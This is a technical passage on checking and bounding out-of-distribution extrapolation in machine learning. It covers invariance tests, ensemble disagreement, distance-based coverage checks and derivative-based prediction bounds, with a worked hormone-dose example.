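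Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They ran more than 700 tests that each left a group of materials out of training, such as all those containing a certain element. On one large database, a graph neural network had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, and simple boosted trees reached this for 68%. The model inputs represented elements by properties such as electronegativity, so most left-out elements fell among those in the training data. In the tests that went badly, such as those on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, most of the test data lay outside the region that the training data covered. More training data hardly helped in those tests and sometimes hurt.

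The check for Rep4Ex-CF should hold out a range of actions. Those actions will still produce many levels seen in training, but the method is designed to work that way.

### Testing linear invariance

The second check of Saengkyongam and colleagues tests whether the encoder's average output changes linearly with the action. They suggest using an existing kernel-based test of conditional moments, which gives a p-value. Its statistic is essentially the penalty Q from training. Rejection means that either the optimisation failed or the model is wrong, and the test can't distinguish the two.

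The analyst should run the test on patients the encoder has not seen. Training lowers Q on the training patients, so a small value there is partly due to the fitting. Choosing λ by whether the test rejects creates the same problem.

Acceptance means little without a rough estimate of the test's power. With 10,000 observations and actions between −1 and 1, the bend in the Z³ encoder is about 2.5 standard errors from zero for an analyst who already knows to look for a cubic term. A general test has less power against this particular shape because it must cover many others, so it will often miss the bend. With only the 6,000 observations between −0.6 and 0.6, the bend is about half a standard error from zero.

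Some wrong encoders, such as one that returns pure noise, pass the test at any sample size, so the analyst should also check that the fitted slope is clearly different from zero. Data from doctors who chose doses by hormone level can also pass. The test does not use the outcome, so it cannot detect a badly estimated outcome function.

### Disagreement between models

Another common check is to train the same model several times from different random starting weights and compare the predictions at a\*. A wide spread is a good reason to distrust them, because at most one can be right. The air-pollution networks of Shen and Meinshausen would have failed this check outside their training range.

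Agreement between the models in an ensemble is much harder to interpret than disagreement. ReLU networks that all continue in the same straight line will agree even where the true curve bends away from it. Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble on a target that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. At unseen distances, the ensemble's error was 2.42 and its disagreement was only 9% of that. Copies of Rep4Ex-CF share an even stronger assumption, because each fits a straight line from dose to hidden variable. They could therefore agree closely at dose 3 even if the gut had stopped absorbing the hormone.

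*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested whether disagreement among networks signals prediction error, using a simulated robot that pushes a block. Three networks predicted the features that a fixed image encoder would extract from the robot's next camera image. Under familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its previous level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

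Khan and Šiljak traced this to the networks having learned to use the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes, which would reveal a slippery floor. More networks of the same kind would have the same limitation. A simpler signal, the difference between the prediction and the next real observation, did double, but it requires an observation under the new conditions, which the hormone trial lacks.

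Some evidence does support using agreement between models as a check. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), rankings based on agreement between image classifiers closely matched rankings by actual performance on two shifted data sets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. This result may not apply to a single extrapolated prediction, which is harder to judge than performance over a whole data set. Classifiers also choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas extrapolation can require extending a curve past its known range.

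*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on models that replace engineering simulations, points out that disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, so its usefulness has to be checked empirically. The analyst can do this on the held-out bands. If the disagreement does not grow where the error grows, there is no reason to rely on it at 3.

### Are the hidden variables in familiar territory?

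PDAE's decoder failed when the shifted hidden variables left the region it had trained on, even though the shifts were correct. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest checking for this with measures of overlap, outlier detection or retraining on the model's own predictions, but they did not test any of these.

The check is easy to compute for Rep4Ex-CF because the last step of the algorithm already adds each residual to the fitted line's value at a\*. The analyst can compare the resulting points with the encodings of the training data. With actions between −1 and 1, standard normal V and 10,000 observations, the highest level in the training data is typically about 4.3. About 10% of the levels at a\* = 3 and about 76% of those at a\* = 5 are above that maximum.

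With several hidden variables there is no single highest level, so the check has to use a distance instead. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) measures how far each training observation is from the rest of the training data, then reports the share of test observations that are farther from the training data than 95% of the training observations are. A second measure also accounts for how far beyond that limit the test observations lie.

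All such measures rely on the encoder, so an error in the encoder can also hide a lack of data. If the encoder returns Z³, the fitted line predicts an average output of 10.8 at a\* = 3. About 270 training observations have outputs above that, so the region looks well covered. But the true average there is 36, and only about 42 training observations have a level above 3.

Reconstruction error is another popular signal, but computing it requires readings from the new condition, so the clinic can use it only if some patients have already received dose 3. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also notes that a flexible autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well, so a low error can be misleading.

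The most direct evidence that distance from the training data can predict accuracy comes from gene perturbations. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) paired three pretrained cell encoders with the same type of decoder and tested them on four cell lines. For each unseen perturbation, they measured the distance from the predicted response to the nearest response in the training data. This score needs no new experiment, and its rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.81 in absolute value. The same distance measured from the true response, which is unknown in advance, reached 0.88.

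Accuracy here is the correlation between predicted and true changes from control cells. It averaged 0.34 to 0.44 over all unseen perturbations, but 0.07 to 0.14 for those whose true response was far from every training response. A linear regression on the decoder's inputs did slightly better on this second group, at 0.14 to 0.16.

A model that copied some training response for every new gene would always have a distance of zero, so the score works only if a model's predictions move away from the training responses when the true responses do. Predicting the response that most perturbations share also raises this correlation, as Viñas Torné and colleagues found, so a good score may partly indicate that a perturbation is typical.

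Distance from the training data can also be a poor guide to whether the data determine a point's value. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) over a small region and tested them further out. Because the function repeats, anyone who knew the formula's period could work out 56% of the distant values from the training data. Those points were on average further from the training data than the other distant points, and the networks disagreed more about them. Rocha and colleagues conclude that distance and disagreement both rank the points backwards. That is true if the ranking is meant to show which values the data could settle given the right formula. But both signals were reasonable warnings about the networks' own predictions, which were about equally wrong on both groups.

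### Reporting bounds instead of a point

When the data do not determine a curve's values outside the training support, an analyst can report a range. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, derive one by assuming that the curve's q-th derivative outside the support stays between the smallest and largest values it takes inside.

For q = 1, this limits the slope. If m and M are the smallest and largest slopes inside the support, then for any x above it,

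max over x₀ of [f(x₀) + m·(x − x₀)] ≤ f(x) ≤ min over x₀ of [f(x₀) + M·(x − x₀)],

where x₀ runs over the support. Every familiar dose x₀ gives a valid pair of limits, and the method keeps the tightest. Higher orders replace the straight lines with Taylor polynomials. Inside the support the two bounds meet, so the method changes nothing there.

In the hormone trial, the slope runs from 0 to 8 and the average score at dose 1 is 5, so the first-order bounds at dose 3 are 5 and 21. The second derivative is 8 throughout, so the second-order bounds coincide at 37. If the gut absorbs every dose, the true score is 37, which matches the second-order result and falls outside the first-order bounds. If absorption stops at 1.5, the true score is 10, but the second-order method still gives 37 with no uncertainty. The first-order bounds contain 10 only by luck, since the slope reaches 12 before the curve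 flattens, exceeding the maximum of 8 that the bounds assume. The trial's data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to choose the order q on other grounds.

Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the bounds minimises the worst-case squared error under their assumption. They also divide the width of the bounds by the standard deviation of the noise to get an extrapolation score. A score above 1 means extrapolation could add more error than the noise does. For the first-order bounds above, the score is about 5.5 if V and U are standard normal. Unlike plain distance, the score depends on the curve, so moving an input far from the data does not widen the bounds if the outcome does not depend on that input.

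The Xtrapolation procedure works with any fitted model. It takes the model's predictions at the training points, estimates derivatives from them using local polynomials weighted by a random forest, and computes the bounds. With several inputs, it handles only first derivatives.

In Pfister and Bühlmann's simulations with 1,600 observations, half of the test points lay outside the training support. When the points were sorted by distance from the training data, the error rose sharply after the first half. Sorting by the extrapolation score delayed the rise until after about three quarters of the points. The design favoured the score, because the true function always satisfied the derivative assumption and depended on only one input, whether there were two or eight.

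Extrapolation-aware prediction intervals were also compared with standard ones on two tasks: predicting the leaf mass of trees from crown area, and predicting the age of abalone from body measurements. All the intervals were meant to contain 80% of outcomes. When the held-out data were chosen at random, the standard intervals from random forests and neural networks did so. When the data were instead divided into eight ranges of crown area or shell length and one range was held out, the standard intervals contained too few outcomes in some ranges. The extrapolation-aware intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide.

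Pfister and Bühlmann take this as evidence that the derivative assumption holds on both data sets, though they say such assumptions cannot be checked in general. The evidence has the same limits as any test on a held-out range. Six of the eight ranges also had training data on both sides, so only the two at the ends tested prediction beyond the range of the training data.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) argues that a framework based on a bounded support may be too restrictive, because regions inside the support with few observations also require extrapolation. The hidden variables of Rep4Ex-CF are an example. If V is normal, every value is inside the support, but a sample of 10,000 reaches only about 4.3.

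In the example with l(z) = z² and actions between −1 and 1, first-order bounds on the outcome as a function of the action run from −2 to 6 at a\* = 3, and miss the true average of 10. If the analyst knew l exactly up to a level of 4.3 and bounded only its continuation, the bounds would put the average between about 9.2 and just under 10, because 90% of the levels fall where l is known. These bounds are much better, but they assume that the straight line from action to level is correct and do not cover an error in it.
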